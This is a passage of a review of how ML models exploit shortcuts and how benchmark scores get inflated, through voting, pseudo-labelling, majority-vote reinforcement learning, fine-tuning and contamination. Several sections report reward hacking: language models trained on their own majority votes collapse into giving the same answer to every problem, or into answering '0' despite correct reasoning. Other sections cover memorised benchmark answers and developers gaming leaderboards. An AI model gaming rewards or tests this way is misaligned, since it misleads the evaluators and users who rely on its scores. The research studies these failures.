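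Mazdarani and Toxtli (2026), in *Beyond the Answer Key*, tested voting on a different kind of alteration. They asked models to check worked solutions to simple equations, some of which contained valid but unusual steps, such as doubling both sides. On the unusual solutions, GPT-OSS 20B judged the final answer correctly 76.3% of the time when it responded once and 32.0% when seven responses were put to a vote. Qwen3-14B fell from 71.7% to 34.4%. Voting may have reinforced a shared tendency to reject unfamiliar steps, but that alone is unlikely to explain such large drops. The single responses came from deterministic decoding and the votes from sampling with little randomness, so most votes should have matched the single response. Voting improved GPT-OSS 20B's accuracy at naming the first wrong step from 24.1% to 35.1%, apparently because the vote nearly always reported no error. The vote was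 right on 96% of the correct solutions and at most 7% of the flawed ones.

Many models prefer answer options in a certain position, such as the first. Shuffling the options disturbs this cue, while resampling leaves it in place. If a model's score for an option is a score for its content plus a bonus for its position, rotating four options through all four positions gives each the same average bonus, so only content decides between them. *Bits or permutations?* (Khan, L and Misri, 2026) gives an example in which a small model with weights compressed to 4 bits chose position A in all four rotations of a question about power failures. The average still favoured the right answer, flashlights and batteries, by 0.38 to 0.24. Without compression, averaging over four rotations raised the accuracy of two small Qwen3 models by 5.3 and 3.8 points.

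The best way to test this mechanism is to give both methods the same number of calls, as *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) did for language models that grade text against a list of possible scores. Averaging ten balanced orderings of the list clearly beat averaging ten runs in a fixed order in 8 of 12 model-dataset combinations, and never clearly lost. The advantage was concentrated in the models with the strongest position bias, as expected if the gain comes from cancelling that bias.

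Newer models have less position bias to cancel. Song, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Jev-Style System One Models*, gave six recent language models 1,700 exam questions with the answer options in eight orders. Voting across the orders improved on a single answer by between 0.5 points for GPT-6.1-sol and 5.6 points for GLM-5.3-Flash. When a model chose the same option in all eight orders, it was still wrong 18–22% of the time. Reordering can't correct those answers, whether they come from a shortcut in the wording or a gap in knowledge.

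## Pseudo-labelling: when a model's own labels correct a shortcut and when they entrench it

Pseudo-labelling trains a model on its own predictions, so unlike averaging, it changes the model itself. If those predictions came from a shortcut, retraining can strengthen the shortcut or nearly remove it. The outcome depends mainly on whether the shortcut still predicts the label in the unlabelled data, and on how accurate the first model is on that data.

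### The algorithm and the appeal of test inputs

Jain, Tsipras and Mądry (2021), in *Combining Diverse Feature Priors*, use a simple version of the algorithm, which many researchers call self-training:

1. Train a model on the labelled data.
2. Use the model to label the unlabelled data.
3. For each class, keep the labels in which the model is most confident.
4. Train the model further on the original labels and the kept ones together.
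5. Go back to step 2 and keep a larger share.

They add 5% of the unlabelled data per round, so after 20 rounds the model trains on all of it. They then train a network from scratch on the true labels and the final pseudo-labels. Other versions keep every pseudo-label above a fixed confidence threshold, or relabel the data after every training step.

Competitors can pseudo-label the test inputs whenever an organiser publishes them, and no other unlabelled data could match the test better. Pseudo-labels can adapt a model to test data from a new source, as in BirdCLEF 2025, but when the training and test data share a source, they mostly add more examples of the same kind, including examples of any shortcut. Competitors who submit code and never see the test inputs must either find another unlabelled collection or do the retraining inside the submitted program.

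### How retraining can shrink a shortcut

*Self-training Avoids Using Spurious Features Under Domain Shift* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2020) proves that self-training can remove a shortcut even though the algorithm has no explicit step for doing so. A simplified example with two features shows why.

Suppose a model scores an image as $F = 2c + s$, where $c$ is the core feature and $s$ is the shortcut. Each equals $+1$ or $-1$, and the model predicts the positive class when $F$ is positive. The two features nearly always agreed in the labelled data, but in the unlabelled data $s$ is unrelated to the class, so it disagrees with $c$ half the time. Images of the positive class score 3 when the features agree and 1 when they disagree, so the model labels both kinds correctly.

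Chen and colleagues retrain with the loss $e^{-\hat{y}F}$, where $\hat{y}$ is the pseudo-label, coded $+1$ or $-1$. Each image then pulls on the weights in proportion to its loss. An image with $\hat{y}F = 3$ has a loss of 0.05 and pulls the shortcut's weight up, because the shortcut agrees with the pseudo-label. An image with $\hat{y}F = 1$, where the shortcut disagrees, has a loss of 0.37 and pulls that weight down. The downward pull is about seven times as strong, so the shortcut's weight falls. Both kinds of image pull the core feature's weight up.

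Now suppose the first model scores images as $c + 2s$. Positive images still score 3 when the features agree, but they score $1 - 2 = -1$ and get the wrong label when the features disagree. On those mislabelled images, the shortcut matches the wrong label and the core feature contradicts it, so retraining raises the weight on the shortcut and lowers the weight on the core feature. The algorithm and the data are the same as before, and only the first model's weights differ.

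The theorem covers linear classifiers whose shortcut follows a normal distribution, with new pseudo-labels after every training step. In this setting, the weight on the shortcut shrinks towards zero if the shortcut is independent of the label in the unlabelled data and the core feature separates the classes well. The first model must also be fairly accurate on the unlabelled data and not rely too heavily on the shortcut.

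Another, less obvious condition is that the images don't fall into isolated groups of very easy and very hard ones. Very easy images have almost no loss, so they barely affect the weights, and a small group of hard images could then determine how the weights change. If the core feature gives no information about those hard images, a larger shortcut weight lowers the loss by moving their scores away from zero, which makes the model more confident about them but no more accurate.

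### A good first model and a poor one

Chen and colleagues tested the theory on neural networks. They coloured handwritten digits so that the colour usually matched the digit in the labelled data but was unrelated to it in the unlabelled and test data. Self-training raised test accuracy from 82% to 91% when the correlation had a strength of 0.95, but lowered it from 72% to 67% when the strength was 0.97. In the second case, the network had scored 98% on data like its training set before self-training, so a leaderboard using such data would not have revealed the problem.

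In a version with two classes of digits, they measured reliance on colour directly by recolouring each test digit many times and recording the network's scores before and after self-training. For 9,251 of 10,000 digits, the average score kept its sign and moved further from zero, while the score varied less with colour. This is good evidence that the gain came from weaker reliance on colour and not just from more training.

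A test on CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, used hair colour as the shortcut for classifying people as men or women. In the labelled data, all the men and none of the women were blond. Self-training on 57,000 unlabelled photographs raised accuracy from 81% to 88%. This may be an easier case than the one in the theory, because the unlabelled photographs kept CelebA's natural mix, in which most blond people are women, so classifying blond people as men was usually wrong rather than just uninformative.

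The theorem assumes that the data are relabelled after every training step, which competitors rarely do. In a small simulation, Chen and colleagues tried a more typical version that discarded uncertain labels and trained for 50 epochs between relabellings. This version also reduced the weights on two shortcuts from 0.33 to zero, and it raised accuracy from 95.9% to 97.5%.

Noisy Student, which Xie, Luong and colleagues introduced for ImageNet in 2020, is the best-known large-scale success of self-training. A teacher network labels a large collection of unlabelled images, and a student network learns from those labels while noise and augmentation make its task harder. Chen and colleagues say its robustness gains are consistent with their theory and suggest that the student may have avoided shortcuts. This is plausible, but the student also trained on more varied images with heavier augmentation,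 either of which could have improved robustness in other ways.

### When the labels preserve the shortcut

Jain and colleagues got much less encouraging results. They gave each class in the labelled part of STL-10, a ten-class set of photographs, its own colour tint, and left the unlabelled and test images untinted. They also built a CelebA task in which all the labelled women were blond and none of the labelled men were. In one version, the unlabelled set was balanced, with 1,000 people for each combination of gender and hair colour. In the other, the unlabelled set followed the same hair-colour rule as the labelled data, without exception.

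They trained an ordinary CNN, a network called BagNet that sees only small patches, and a network that sees only black-and-white edge drawings. These are test accuracies in per cent before and after self-training:

| Network | Tinted STL-10 | CelebA, balanced unlabelled data | CelebA, unlabelled data with the shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary CNN | 14.0 → 17.6 | 67.1 → 71.6 | 67.1 → 73.3 |
| Small patches | 13.1 → 13.5 | 69.4 → 64.9 | 69.4 → 69.2 |
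| Edges only | 56.0 → 57.3 | 80.9 → 85.7 | 80.9 → 80.5 |

The tint was absent from the unlabelled STL-10 images, so one of Chen and colleagues' conditions held. But the networks that received colour input started barely above the 10% accuracy expected from guessing, so most of their pseudo-labels must have been wrong. On the balanced CelebA data, a network that relied only on hair colour would label all 2,000 blond people as women and be wrong about half of them. Retraining on such labels trains it to ignore the face, which is how Jain and colleagues explain the patch network's decline. The edge network, whose input doesn't show hair colour directly, improved.

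The ordinary CNN improved despite starting slightly below the patch network, so starting accuracy can't be the whole explanation. Perhaps the CNN could learn more from whole faces. The two studies don't contradict each other, because Chen and colleagues' CelebA network started at 81% accuracy and had about 14 times as many unlabelled photographs.

The last column is closest to a competition whose test set is drawn the same way as its training set. The networks that had access to colour labelled the unlabelled photographs almost perfectly, but nothing in those photographs pushed them to stop relying on hair. The ordinary CNN gained 6 points, but a fresh network trained on its labels reached only 69.1%. Self-training seems to have left the shortcut in place without clearly strengthening it.

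### Who bears the remaining errors

Overall accuracy does not show how unevenly the errors are spread across groups. Jain and colleagues report accuracy by group for fresh networks trained on the pseudo-labels, using the balanced CelebA data. The last row of the table uses labels from co-training, a remedy described below.

| Source of the pseudo-labels | Blond women | Other women | Blond men | Other men |
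|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary CNN | 97.8% | 47.1% | 55.6% | 95.9% |
| Small patches | 97.3% | 35.4% | 41.7% | 96.3% |
| Edges and patches, co-trained | 96.9% | 86.7% | 79.4% | 97.5% |

After ordinary self-training, the networks still misclassified about half the people who didn't fit the rule, although half the unlabelled photographs showed such people. There are no figures for each group from before self-training, so it is unclear whether self-training widened the gap. The figures for blond men are also uncertain because the test set contains only 180 of them.

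Confidence filters could make such gaps worse. If a model is most confident about people who fit the shortcut, most of the early pseudo-labels will be for them. Jain and colleagues balance the kept labels by predicted class, but this doesn't help because a class can make up half of the set and still consist almost entirely of blond women.

### Co-training networks with different biases

Co-training uses two models that receive different evidence. In Jain and colleagues' version, the edge network and the patch network take turns adding their most confident labels to a common pool, and both then train on the pool. If the two networks label an image differently, it can enter the pool once with each label. At the end, a new ordinary network trains on the true labels and the pooled ones.

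On the balanced CelebA data, the final network reached 92.0%, compared with 86.6% for one trained on the edge network's labels alone, so each network apparently contributed something the other lacked. On tinted STL-10, co-training raised the patch network from 13% to 55%, but the final network scored 57.9%, about the same as the 57.8% from training on the edge network's labels alone. A competitor who suspected that colour was the shortcut could have just used the edge network here.

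Exchanging labels during training also worked better than averaging afterwards. An ensemble of the self-trained edge and patch networks scored 48.3% on tinted STL-10, well below the 57.3% the edge network scored alone.

Co-training helps less when the unlabelled data also contain the shortcut. On that version of CelebA, a final network trained on the co-trained pair's labels reached 78.5% accuracy, compared with 69.1% for one trained on the ordinary CNN's labels. But the edge network had scored 80.9% before it was trained on any pseudo-labels.

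Competitors may have little incentive to use co-training if their test contains the same shortcuts as the training data. On ordinary STL-10, the edge and patch pair scored 67.3% with 1,000 labelled images, compared with 61.2% for two ordinary networks, but with 4,000 it scored 77.4% to their 78.9%. Edge drawings and small patches both discard useful information, and losing it matters more once there are enough labels to learn from it.

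### Language models trained on their own majority answers

A language model can also train on labels chosen by majority vote among its own answers. In *TTRL*, Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025) sampled 64 answers to each test question and used the most common one as the label. They then rewarded every answer that matched the label, using reinforcement learning, which makes rewarded answers more likely. The model never saw the true answers, but it did train on the test questions.

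Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a small open model, improved from 12.9% to 40.2% accuracy on AIME 2024, a mathematics contest for strong school pupils, and from 46.7% to 83.4% on the easier MATH-500. Its accuracy on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, fell from 29.1% to 27.7%. Training on one benchmark also raised its scores on the others, so it had not merely memorised its answers to particular questions.

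After training, single answers were more accurate than the original model's majority vote, even though that vote supplied the first labels. Zuo and colleagues attribute this partly to the fact that a wrong label can still give mostly correct rewards. Suppose 17 of 100 answers agree on a wrong number, 5 are right, and the other 78 are wrong in various ways. The wrong number becomes the label, but the 78 other wrong answers correctly get no reward. On AIME 2024, only 37% of the initial labels were right, but 92% of the rewards were.

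That can't fully explain the improvement, because in the example every answer that earns a reward is wrong. Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026), in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, offer a better explanation. Training adds the effects of many questions into a single update of the model's weights. In typical batches, a question's own label accounted for less than 1% of the change in the model's output on that question. The combined effect of wrong labels grows with the number of questions if the labels push in the same direction, but only with the square root of that number if they push in unrelated directions. For 256 wrong labels of equal strength, the combined effect is 256 times that of one label in the first case and 16 times in the second.

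Wilson and colleagues tested this by corrupting true rewards. Flipping 30% of them at random hardly changed the expected direction of the update. They then flipped 20% according to length, choosing the longest correct answers and the shortest incorrect ones. The cosine between the resulting direction and the correct one fell to 0.29, where 1 means the directions are identical. When they flipped 31% this way, the update pointed slightly away from the correct direction. The errors of real majority votes on mathematics were about as scattered as random ones.

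Wilson and colleagues' result fits the CelebA experiments well, although they didn't study image shortcuts. When a network judges gender by hair, all its labelling errors come from that one rule, so adding more unlabelled photographs won't cancel them. The same reasoning suggests that majority-vote training should do badly when a language model has a widespread misconception or responds to the same misleading cue in many questions.

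### When a model learns to agree with itself

Majority-vote training rewards agreement, whether or not the answer is right. He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, show that the method amplifies the model's initial preference. If the majority answer has probability $p$, fully optimising the reward once changes this to

$$p' = \frac{p\,e^{1/\beta}}{p\,e^{1/\beta} + 1 - p},$$

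where $\beta$ is the strength of a penalty for moving away from the current model. With $\beta = 1$, a probability of 40% becomes 64%, and then 83% after another round. Correctness doesn't appear in the formula. When the researchers trained a model on single problems with a similar reward for confidence, its preferred answer changed between right and wrong in only 3 of 25 cases.

Over longer runs, accuracy tends to rise and then fall. *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues, 2025) found that majority-vote training initially worked about as well as training on true answers. On DAPO, a large set of difficult mathematics problems, accuracy peaked after about 400–600 steps and then collapsed, while the model's reward for agreeing with itself rose sharply. The model had begun to write nearly random text followed by almost the same final answer to every problem,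 which earns a perfect reward because all the samples agree.

*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) gives an example of such reward hacking. After 846 training steps on science questions, a small Qwen model answered "0" to both a question about dissolving sugar and one about a spinning wheel, even though its written reasoning contained the correct result each time.

This collapse doesn't necessarily conflict with Wilson and colleagues' finding that errors cancel, because their main comparison covers only the first 20 steps. Over the nine steps for which they tracked accumulation, the errors already added up slightly faster than unrelated errors would. Giving every question the same answer is an extreme case of errors that follow a common rule.

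Small question sets are safer. In experiments by He and colleagues, the same model trained for 600 steps stayed stable on sets of 32 or 128 problems but collapsed on sets of 512 or more. Shafayat and colleagues suggest that a model soon settles on an answer to each question in a small set, after which the reward no longer pushes it to change. In a large set, new questions keep arriving, and giving the same answer to all of them becomes the easiest way to make its answers agree. This may be why training on a short benchmark can work so well. Even training on 32 problems whose majority answers were almost all wrong improved the model's accuracy on other problems.

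Shafayat and colleagues also delayed or avoided collapse by training on the easiest third of the problems, and by taking all the labels from the original model instead of updating them. Fixed labels performed about as well as updated ones in their experiment. However, Wilson and colleagues found that labels from the original model were nearly as accurate as fresh ones but gave much less of the useful update.

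Better voting can fix only part of the problem. *What If Consensus Lies?* (2026) proposes accepting a majority answer only when agreement is strong, and teaching the model which answers to avoid. In *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) distinguish errors caused by drawing too few samples from those the model would make with any number of samples. They reduce the harm from sampling errors, but conclude that the model's own bias generally can't be identified without outside supervision.

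True labels raise accuracy more than majority labels even before any collapse. After 20 steps in Wilson and colleagues' experiment, the accuracy of a 64-answer vote on MATH-500 had risen from 74.7% to 77.2% with majority labels and to 84.5% with true ones. A few true labels can also show when to stop training. Shafayat and colleagues held out 1% of DAPO for this, and stopping when accuracy on that set peaked gave nearly the best results on the other tests too. In a competition, the public leaderboard could serve the same purpose.

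## Fine-tuning on the benchmark: distorted features, narrow skills and memorised answers

Pseudo-labels substitute for true labels. When an organiser supplies true labels, competitors usually fine-tune a pretrained network on them, which raises its score on similar data but can lower its accuracy on other data. Gavrikov and Keuper compared networks trained from scratch and found that most modern training recipes improved both ImageNet accuracy and robustness. A pretrained network can lose more accuracy on other data because it starts with features learned from a much broader collection than the benchmark.

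### How fine-tuning distorts features

The early layers of an image network turn the picture into features, and the output layer turns the features into a score for each class. A pretrained network's output layer rarely has the right classes for a new task, so competitors replace it with one that has random weights. They can then train only the new output layer (linear probing) or the whole network (full fine-tuning).

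Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution*, analyse a very small network in which the two methods give different results:

$$f(x) = v^\top B x,$$

where the matrix $B$ computes the features and the vector $v$ is the output layer. Linear probing leaves $B$ alone. Full fine-tuning adjusts both to reduce the squared error $L = \sum_i (v^\top B x_i - y_i)^2$ on the training examples, and the gradient for the features is

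$$\nabla_B L = 2\sum_i \left(v^\top B x_i - y_i\right) v\, x_i^\top.$$

The term in brackets is the network's error on example $i$. A random output layer makes large errors at first, so the gradients to the features can be large even if the features were already good. The last term, $x_i^\top$, limits the change to directions that appear in the training inputs. If a direction $u$ is perpendicular to every training input, then $x_i^\top u = 0$ and $Bu$ stays exactly the same. Fine-tuning therefore changes the features for inputs like the training data but not for inputs unlike them, and the same output layer has to work for both. Kumar and colleagues call this feature distortion.

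For a small numerical case, suppose an input has two numbers, one that is non-zero only for photographs and one that is non-zero only for drawings. The pretrained network has a single feature, which responds with strength 3 to both, and the right output is 20 for both. An output weight of $20/3 \approx 6.67$ would be perfect. A competitor now fine-tunes the network on photographs only, with the output weight starting at zero. In this model, when the training steps are very small, the square of the output weight and the square of the feature's response to photographs grow by the same amount. Training stops when their product reaches 20:

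| Method | Response to photographs | Response to drawings | Output weight | Output for photographs | Output for drawings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probing | 3 | 3 | 6.67 | 20 | 20 |
| Full fine-tuning | 5 | 3 | 4 | 20 | 12 |

Both methods fit the photographs perfectly, so they score the same on an in-distribution test. But full fine-tuning made the feature respond more strongly to photographs and then settled on a smaller output weight, which is too small for drawings. The data contain no shortcut, so fine-tuning can make a network less robust even if the network never learns one.

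The main theorem puts a lower limit on the error of full fine-tuning outside the span of the training data. The limit depends on how badly the starting output layer $v_0$ matches the ideal one $v_\star$, measured by

$$\varphi^2 = \left|(v_0^\top v_\star)^2 - (v_\star^\top v_\star)^2\right|,$$

and it holds at every moment of training, so stopping early doesn't avoid the problem. If the pretrained features are perfect, linear probing has no error on any input. If they are imperfect, full fine-tuning does better on in-distribution data because it can repair them there.

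The formula for $\varphi^2$ also suggests that training the output layer first and then fine-tuning everything would fix the problem. In the numerical example, the second stage would start with an output weight of 6.67 and no error, so the gradient would be zero and the features would not change.

### The measured trade-off

Kumar and colleagues compared the three methods on six image datasets and ten shifted test sets. These are accuracies in per cent:

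| Test | Full fine-tuning | Output layer only | Output layer first, then everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of six in-distribution tests | 85.1 | 82.9 | 85.7 |
| Average of ten shifted tests | 59.3 | 66.2 | 68.9 |
| Trained on sketches, tested on photographs, clip art and paintings | 55.5 | 79.7 | 80.7 |
| Trained on satellite images of North America, tested on Africa and Europe | 32.0 | 36.6 | 36.8 |
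| Trained on CIFAR-10, tested on a near-replica of it | 92.3 | 82.7 | 93.5 |

Full fine-tuning scored 2 points higher than linear probing on data like the training set, but 7 points lower on shifted data. It did better on only two of the ten shifted sets, both designed to replicate the original test. Even when the researchers used the shifted data to choose the stopping point and learning rate, full fine-tuning reached only 61.3% accuracy, compared with 67.1% for linear probing.

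The evidence for the mechanism is more mixed. On one dataset, full fine-tuning moved the features of in-distribution images by an average distance of 0.0188 and those of shifted images by 0.0167. The difference is in the predicted direction but small, probably because real photographs of unfamiliar animals still share a lot with the training images. Training the output layer before full fine-tuning cut both distances by a factor of almost 20, which is better evidence that the randomly initialised output layer causes most of the movement.

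Leaderboard competitors have little reason to avoid the damage, though they would usually have little to lose by fixing it. Training the output layer first matched or beat full fine-tuning on five of the six in-distribution tests. The exception was the satellite images, where it scored 51.8% and full fine-tuning scored 56.5%. A competitor ranked on North American images would have chosen full fine-tuning and lost about 5 points on images from Africa and Europe.

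CLIP, the network pretrained on images and text, is the best-known case. When OpenAI introduced it in 2021, adapting it to ImageNet raised its ImageNet accuracy but did not improve its average accuracy under shift. In a later CLIP experiment by Kumar and colleagues, the results depended heavily on the method of adaptation. Full fine-tuning scored 81.7% on ImageNet and linear probing scored 79.7%, but on four shifted versions of ImageNet, full fine-tuning averaged about 48% and linear probing about 58%. The gap was largest on artistic renditions, where full fine-tuning scored 52.4% and linear probing 70.6%.

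These results are now mainly of historical interest because better adaptation methods exist. Competitors can train the output layer first, and they can also average the weights from before and after fine-tuning. In Lin and colleagues' comparison, averaging the weights kept all of the ImageNet gain and made the model more accurate on shifted images than the original CLIP.

### Core features that survive but count for too little

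A network can learn the right features and still have poor accuracy under shift. *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (2022) argues that ordinary training on data with a shortcut still teaches a network the core features well enough, and that the problem is how the output layer weights them. The proposed remedy, Deep Feature Reweighting, keeps all the earlier layers and retrains the output layer on a small set of images with balanced groups. For the waterbird task, that means as many waterbirds on land as on water. The background then no longer predicts the label, so giving it much weight doesn't help the new output layer classify the images.

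This agrees with the earlier finding by Hermann, Chen and Kornblith that a simple classifier could identify an object's shape from the features of a network that classified images mostly by texture. It is also encouraging for anyone repairing a competition model, since retraining one layer takes little compute.

However, retraining the last layer is not always sufficient. *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* (Le, Schlötterer and Seifert, 2023) examined the method on realistic medical data. It could improve accuracy for the group on which the network did worst, but the retrained network remained susceptible to spurious correlations. One possible reason is that retraining the output layer can only change how much weight each feature gets. If an earlier layer has merged the diseased tissue and the hospital's mark into one feature, changing the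 output weights can't separate them.

The method also requires knowing the shortcut in advance, because the groups can't be balanced otherwise. A competitor would probably lose points by using the method if the test set contains the shortcut.

### What language models lose elsewhere

Fine-tuning a language model usually keeps its output layer, which already predicts words, so a random output layer is less likely to be the problem. Training on a narrow task can still damage the model's other abilities.

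*Breaking Barriers* (2025) compares language models before and after reinforcement learning on 16 benchmarks. These are the accuracies in per cent for three of its pairs:

| Benchmark | Pair 1 | Pair 3 | Pair 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics (MATH-500) | 84.2 → 89.2 | 46.4 → 79.8 | 8.0 → 77.4 |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 74.7 → 82.3 | 76.6 → 88.8 | 81.2 → 91.7 |
| Checking statements against tables | 66.8 → 69.4 | 64.2 → 7.1 | 65.0 → 68.8 |
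| Legal questions | 58.6 → 59.7 | 61.1 → 33.9 | 55.0 → 52.7 |
| Medical exam questions | 26.1 → 24.2 | 26.6 → 2.5 | 40.1 → 35.5 |

All three models improved at mathematics, but only one of them collapsed elsewhere. That model had most likely stopped giving its answers in the form the grading program expected, and probably hadn't lost knowledge. Each statement about a table is either true or false, so guessing would get about half of them right, far more than the model's 7.1%. A user would still find the model much less useful, but a little more training might repair it. The smaller declines in pair 4 are harder to explain this way.

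A narrowly trained skill may also be fragile. In *Fine Until Fine-Tuned Further* (2026), researchers trained adapters (small sets of extra weights) for mathematical reasoning and then trained them further on general instructions. Under a harsh version of the later training, adapters drilled on repeated solutions lost an average of 39.7 points more than a comparison model (range 12.6 to 61.1). Under a gentler version, the extra loss was 14.7 points. But the effect may not extend to every skill. When the skill was multiplying long numbers and sorting, the drilled model lost 30% of its accuracy after later training, while the two comparison models lost 23% and 33%.

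*Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (2025) points to the length of pretraining as another influence. The paper fine-tunes successive checkpoints of three open models, chooses the learning rate by the score on the fine-tuning task, and then tests the resulting models on ten other benchmarks. Leaderboard competitors choose settings in much the same way, but they usually don't test on other benchmarks.

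### Contamination, task training and ordinary practice

A language model can improve on a benchmark for very different reasons. For example, GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, asks how many pages a man writes in a year if he sends each of two friends a three-page letter twice a week. One model may have seen this question and its answer, 624, during training. This is an example of contamination, the presence of test questions or close copies of them in the training data. Another model may have trained on thousands of short word problems with worked solutions in GSM8K's style. A third may have learned arithmetic and reading from a wide range of texts.

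Contamination is hard to rule out. Developers commonly search their training data for strings of words from the test, but this misses paraphrased questions and datasets derived from the benchmark, as *BAITBENCH* (2026) notes in its review of earlier work. The review also covers older forms of leakage. Samples from the same source, such as two scans of one patient, can end up in both the training and test data, and a 2012 study found this in winning competition entries. Competitors can also learn about a hidden test set by querying it repeatedly, without seeing any of its questions.

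In *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) define "training on the test task" as any use of knowledge about the test's tasks during training. This includes adding question-and-answer data to pretraining and choosing pretraining data by how much it raises benchmark scores. They don't consider it cheating. Developers can also train on the test task for chat leaderboards that rank models by votes, or for tests of alignment.

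To estimate its effect, they compared 56 models, some trained before November 2023 and some after, and fitted the formula

$$A = \alpha \max(0, \log C - c_e) + \theta N + r + \epsilon,$$

where $A$ is accuracy, $C$ is the computation used in pretraining, $c_e$ is the point at which models start to beat guessing, $r$ is the accuracy of guessing, and $\epsilon$ is noise. $N$ is 1 for newer models and 0 for older ones, so $\theta$ is the advantage of newer models that had the same amount of computation. It was 7 points on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, and 19 points on GSM8K.

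Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues then fine-tuned every model on the same task data, using about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks for MMLU and about 600,000 mathematics problems for GSM8K. Both advantages shrank to 0.5 points, too small to distinguish from zero. Older models gained a lot from the extra training and newer models gained little, as one would expect if the newer ones had already had such training. The researchers also deliberately reproduced the gap by fine-tuning only some of the older models, which gave those models an advantage of 8.6 points on MMLU and 22.3 on GSM8K. Fine-tuning all of the older models removed it again.

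A further experiment helps to separate task training from contamination. The ARC and HellaSwag benchmarks normally score a model by which answer it rates as the most likely continuation of the question. Newer models had no clear advantage in that form, but they did much better when the prompt listed the four options and asked for a choice, as MMLU does. The newer models had become better at multiple choice, and memorised questions can't easily explain the difference because the questions were the same in both forms.

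The results for GSM8K are more ambiguous, because practice on 600,000 mathematics problems teaches a model the format and presumably some mathematics too. Equal scores after equal practice show that the newer models had no other large advantage on this test, but what they had learned may still be useful outside it. Distinguishing mathematical skill from familiarity with the format requires questions that differ from the benchmark in form as well as content.

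### Rewritten questions

Rewriting a benchmark's questions is the textual equivalent of removing a cue from an image. If a model relies on having seen the exact wording or numbers, its accuracy should fall when they change, provided the new questions are as difficult as the originals, which is hard to ensure.

Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024), in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, hired people to write 1,205 new problems in the style of GSM8K without help from language models. They matched the new problems to GSM8K in number of solution steps and size of answers. Other annotators, shown five problems of which one was new, picked out the new one 22% of the time, when guessing would give 20%. In 15 minutes, people solved an average of 4.1 GSM8K problems or 4.4 new ones.

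Some models scored up to 8% lower on the new problems than on GSM8K, and the Phi and Mistral families showed a gap at almost every model size. Models that gave a higher probability to the text of GSM8K's questions tended to have larger gaps (a rank correlation of about 0.6), which suggests partial memorisation. But the leading models of the time had almost no gap. Phi-2 lost 6% but still solved more than half of the new problems, so memorisation had inflated its score but did not account for most of it.

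Many little-known models near the top of the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of open models, did substantially worse on the new problems than on GSM8K. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the models' developers had mainly been gaming the benchmark. A ranking by GSM8K score alone would have placed these models above others that were as good or better at new problems.

*GSM-Symbolic* (2024) used a less labour-intensive method, turning 100 GSM8K questions into templates and generating 50 variants of each by changing names and numbers. Of 25 models, 21 scored higher on the original questions than they typically did on the variants, although the drop for GPT-4o was negligible. Many readers took the study as evidence that language models don't really reason.

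That conclusion weakened when Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026) retested 20 of the same models in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*. All 5,000 variants come from 100 questions, so they carry much less information than 5,000 separate questions would. At 80% accuracy, the standard error on the 100 originals alone is 4 points. Długosz and colleagues therefore used a statistical model that gives each question its own difficulty, and found a significant change for 8 of the 20 models. Chance alone would produce about one, so some of the drops are probably real, but far fewer than the original study implied.

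The variants also turned out to contain larger numbers than the originals, which makes the arithmetic harder. The researchers measured this by adding up the logarithms of the whole numbers in each question,

$$\gamma = \sum_{n} \log_{10} n,$$

so a question with the numbers 3 and 250 scores about 2.9. Once they allowed for $\gamma$, the change was no longer significant for four of the eight models. This also weakens the argument from 21 of 25 models moving in the same direction, since harder arithmetic would push them all that way. For two models, gemma-2-9b and Mathstral-7B, the researchers found no explanation except learned patterns.

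Testing on random variants can also overstate a model's robustness. In *LPDS*, Mondorf, Bell and colleagues (2026) searched for the variants that were hardest for a given model, using templates from GSM-Symbolic and from two sets of finance and engineering problems. They estimated a variant's difficulty by how far the model's internal activity on it was from its activity on variants it had solved. Accuracy dropped up to five times as much on the variants they found as on random ones. This shows that a model can solve one version of a problem and fail another with the same logic. It is weaker evidence of memorisation, because a search for failures will find variants with awkward arithmetic as readily as ones with unfamiliar wording.

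Mondorf and colleagues also fine-tuned models on the variants. Training on hard variants improved robustness more consistently than training on easy ones. So fine-tuning on material derived from a benchmark need not narrow a skill, and the effect depends on which examples the developer picks.

Both 2026 studies used only open models from 2024 or earlier, not current leading models. Zhang and colleagues' results suggest that the gap on school mathematics closes as models improve. Mistral Large was the only Mistral model without a gap, and the company seems unlikely to have cleaned the training data of that model alone. Its training data probably included some of the questions, but the model could also solve new ones. Current models are much stronger, so their gap on such problems is probably small whether or not they have memorised the originals. On harder benchmarks, where a model can't yet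 solve most new questions, memorised answers could still raise its score substantially.

### Memorised answers inside a model

Some of the most direct evidence of memorisation comes from reinforcement learning. In 2025, Shao and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-Math, a family of small open models, improved substantially on public mathematics benchmarks even when the models were rewarded at random or for wrong answers. Such rewards contain no information about how to solve the problems, so the improvement had to come from something already in the models.

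*Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) attributes Qwen's gains from incorrect rewards mainly to contamination. Qwen had memorised problems from MATH-500, and on a clean benchmark only correct rewards improved its scores consistently. Zuo and colleagues' large gain on MATH-500 from majority-vote training came from the same model family, so part of it may have been recall. They also found that training on one benchmark improved scores on others, but this doesn't rule out recall if the model had memorised those as well.

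Yan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Rewards Paradox*, looked for the memorised answers inside Qwen2.5-Math-7B. They first gave models only the beginning of each question and checked whether the models could complete the question and answer it correctly. Qwen2.5-Math-7B and the newer Qwen3-8B could often do this on contaminated benchmarks, while Llama-3.1-8B and OLMo-2-7B showed no such memorisation.

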